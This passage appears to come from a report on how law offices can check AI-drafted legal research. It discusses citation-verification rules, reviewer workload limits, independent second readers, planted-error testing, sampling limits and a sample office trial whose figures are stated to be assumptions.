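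The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had many of these procedures and still submitted AI errors to the court in a New York bankruptcy case. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* reports that the firm required lawyers to complete two training modules before using AI and tracked their completion. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the firm told the judge that its lawyers had not followed its AI policies and that a second review had also missed the false citations. An opposing law firm pointed out the errors.

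Williams relies on *Withers*, where the firm's policy didn't specify how much verification was enough. That example is weaker than it looks because the partner verified nothing. A published error rate would not have helped her, though a simple rule might have if somebody had enforced it.

### Opening every cited case

One obvious, simple rule is that someone must open and read every case the document cites, which they can do without knowing an error rate. Williams partly concedes this by calling citation checking a defined task with adequate tools.

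A supervisor can also see whether people follow the rule. Wingate (2025), a letter from a federal trial judge in Mississippi, explains how an order with AI errors reached the public docket. A law clerk had drafted it with the AI tool Perplexity, and the draft skipped the several levels of review that the judge's chambers normally used. Now a second clerk must independently review every draft, and staff print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. Printing the cases doesn't ensure anyone reads them, but a draft without the printouts is visibly unfinished and therefore harder to post by mistake.

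A reviewer can follow the rule by opening a case and still read only the passage the model quoted. Verma warns that reviewers may also miss misrepresented cases if they accept the model's explanation at face value. The rule also doesn't catch omissions, because there is no citation to open. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. Together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

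The rule also gives an office no grounds for checking less, which Opinion 512 allows only after testing. An office can therefore adopt the rule today for errors in the text, but it still needs evidence to decide how long to search for missing cases, how much work one reviewer can handle and which checks it can safely skip.

### Limits on workload

Offices can try several measures against tired or careless review. No study appears to have tested any of them on lawyers who check AI-generated research, so the evidence comes from hospitals, airports and laboratories.

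The best-developed workload limit applies to the technicians who examine cervical smears for abnormal cells. According to *Informatics applied to cytology*, American technicians may screen at most 100 slides in eight hours and 12.5 in an hour (4.8 minutes per slide), and must record their counts. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts* cites research in which cutting the time per slide from 5 minutes to 3.7 raised false negatives from 3.8% to 7.0%.

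At the 19 minutes per citation assumed in the memo example, a reviewer who checks for four hours a day can check about twelve citations. That is a reasonable daily limit, but only as a starting point, because citations vary more than slides do. Smear laboratories count some kinds of slide as half a slide, and a law office could similarly count a background citation as a fraction of one that supports the memo's conclusion.

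An office should also be careful about raising its daily review limit when it buys a checking tool. American regulators doubled the limit to 200 slides a day for technicians who use a computer imaging system, although the effect on their diagnoses was unclear.

### A second reader

Two readers who each catch 70% of errors will together catch 91% if they miss errors independently, but only 70% if the second reader just repeats the first one's judgement.

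Hospitals show how easily a second check can stop being independent of the first. Nurses often have to double-check medicines before giving them to a patient. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations in which nurses did more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and these checks didn't significantly reduce errors. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports mixed results from laboratory studies in which two people searched for rare targets.

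A second reader should not see the AI's reasoning. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on AI predictions that came with an explanation, and much of the increase was in reliance on wrong predictions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that showing people the steps an AI agent had taken gave them useful context but could also give them a reason to rely on the agent too much. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

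The second reader could check a sentence from the memo against the decision it cites, without seeing the model's explanation or the first reader's notes. To find omissions, the second reader could run a fresh search using only the client's facts and the legal question.

A full second reading can take longer than the time AI saved. In the memo example with eight citations, AI saved 118 minutes, but rereading all eight cases would take 152. Rereading only the four most important cases would take 76 minutes, which leaves a saving of 42 minutes.

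### Planted errors

An office can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting some and counting how many they find. Airports do this with software that adds images of guns or bombs to X-rays of real luggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require this software, and that airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too much. It adds that some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective.

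Measuring each reviewer separately matters because an average can hide large differences between them. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* describes a smear laboratory where the overall detection rate was 85% to 88%, but individual technicians' rates ranged from 64% to 100%.

Planted errors may also improve detection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested this on students who searched for letters on a screen. In one experiment, extra trials with a known target raised the share of rare targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another, students searched for two letters, and planting only one of them did not help them find the other. If the same holds for lawyers, planting only invented cases will make reviewers better at spotting invented cases but not misstated holdings.

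The best errors to plant are ones the office has already caught in real memos, because artificial ones may be too easy to spot. *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can overstate how many real errors reviewers catch. In its experiment, AI reviewers caught one kind of planted error 89% of the time and the other kinds between 44% and 67% of the time.

Reviewers should know that the office plants errors, but not when. They probably won't be able to tell which errors were planted. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers added known cancer cases to the normal work of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported noticing the additions. In law, a planted error could end up in a court filing, so the safest place for one is a memo from a closed case or a copy that nobody can file.

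### Time and responsibility

Reviewers rely more on AI when they are under time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI advice. Half of the images had a time limit, and the experts relied more on the AI for those. Wrong advice didn't overturn correct answers more often under the time limit, but when it did, the final answers were further from the truth.

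This is a reason to finish drafts well before the filing date and to reserve hours for checking. But extra time alone may not be enough. People still tended to miss rare targets when they were made to wait before answering, or when they were shown which parts of the screen they had not looked at.

The evidence on naming a responsible person is mixed. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose job applicants with the help of an AI system. Participants checked more when told that the system could make errors, but not when told that they were responsible for the decision. Kupfer and colleagues also cite a flight-simulator study in which responsibility reduced automation bias, and another in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

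Putting a reviewer's name beside each citation is still useful in practice. In *Lexos*, a log of who had read each case, when they read it, and whether it supported the sentence citing it would have shown before filing which checks nobody had done. Kupfer and colleagues' evidence suggests that the named reviewer should also see examples of the tool's mistakes.

### Why sampling works for documents but not for briefs

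Checking only a sample would save far more time than any of these measures, and lawyers already do this in document review. Once a team has decided which documents to hand over, it can take a random sample of the rest and count how many are relevant. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, calls this an elusion test.

Suppose a team marks 4,000 documents as relevant and discards 100,000. It samples 1,500 of the discarded ones and finds that 15, or 1%, are relevant. It has probably missed about 1,000 relevant documents in all, so it has found roughly 4,000 of 5,000, a recall of 80%.

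This works partly because the collection is fixed. Williams adds that people can judge a sample at reasonable cost, and that the legal standard is a rate, so a court can accept a search that misses some documents. A brief meets none of these conditions. Judging one can take as much work as writing it, and one false case makes it a failure, even if the other citations are good.

Random spot-checking can also easily miss a false citation. If one of twenty citations is false and the reviewer checks five at random, the chance of finding it is 25%. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to check nineteen.

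Even document review can go wrong if the sample is badly designed. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* describes a 2024 comparison in which an estimate based only on discarded documents put recall at 94%, while a sample of the whole collection put it at 65%. One possible cause is that nobody rechecks the documents already marked relevant, some of which may be irrelevant. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) adds that recall estimates are valid only when the people judging relevance are independent, a condition litigators seldom meet.

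An office can still sample finished memos to learn how well its process works, but the sample can't show that the next brief is free of errors. *Counting the Bandages* calculates that an office would have to audit about 300 memos and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of memos contain one. A small office would probably be using a different model by the time it had audited that many.

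### A trial that an office can run

Williams says that offices already run their own tests, but complains that the tests are small, differ from one another and stay private. Many offices have no measurements. In one survey Williams cites, 83% of in-house legal leaders could not tell whether their AI spending was working. A small trial is still worth running if the office times the whole job and checks the finished work.

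1. Take 24 research questions from closed cases, so that no client depends on the answers, and pair them by area of law and difficulty.
2. Give both questions in a pair to the same lawyer, and toss a coin to decide which one the lawyer answers with AI.
3. Time everything until the memo is ready to use, including prompting, checking, repairs and the second reader's work. Use a timer, because people's own estimates are unreliable.
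4. Before the second reader starts, have a coordinator plant between none and four errors in each memo, including some deleted authorities. Leave the time spent repairing these out of the totals.
5. Remove any planted errors that remain. Then ask an experienced lawyer who doesn't know which memos used AI to count the errors left in the final versions.

The results might look like this. All the figures are assumptions.

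| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Research, prompting and writing, hours per memo | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Author's own checking | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Second reader | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Repairs | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| **Total hours per memo** | **6.2** | **4.8** |
| Planted invented cases found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Planted misquotations found | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Planted misstated holdings found | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
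| Deleted authorities found | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Other errors left in the 12 final memos | 2 | 5 |

AI saves 1.4 hours per memo over the whole job, or 23%. Timing only the drafting would put the saving at 3.8 hours. The twelve memos written with AI also contain three more errors in total. Dividing the 16.8 hours saved on those memos by three gives 5.6 hours, so AI is worth using only if an error that gets through takes less than 5.6 hours to put right. A wrong page number in an internal memo takes far less time than that, but an invented case in a brief can take far more. The office might therefore keep using AI for internal memos and add checks before using it for briefs. It should also improve its search for missing authorities before adding another check of quotations.

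This trial is too small to settle much. The second readers found 17 of the 24 errors planted in memos written without AI, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 87%. The difference between two and five remaining errors could easily be luck. Even METR's trial of software developers, with 246 tasks, could reliably detect only differences of about 25% or more, according to *Counting the Bandages*. People who know they are in a trial may also check more carefully than usual. The office would learn more by repeating the trial with each new model, recording the tool's version and the type of question, and pooling results with other offices that use the same form.

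### Signs that review has become a formality

Between trials, a supervisor can watch for signs that people are completing the review without checking much.

- Reviewers approve memos faster than anyone could read the cases, or the database log shows that they opened fewer decisions than the memo cites.
- Their comments deal with typing errors and style but never with what a case decided. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who missed hidden faults often made only generic checks.
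- Almost every memo passes at the first attempt. Williams points out that this may mean a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer. Planted errors can show which.
- The second reader signs straight after the first, using the same notes. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes double-checking on children's wards as "performative at best". One nurse saw no reason to recheck a repeated dose because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".
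- Reviewers notice problems but leave the text as it is. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of planted errors. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% they revised where it was right.
- The office has a signed form for every memo, but nobody can name the last error that a reviewer caught.
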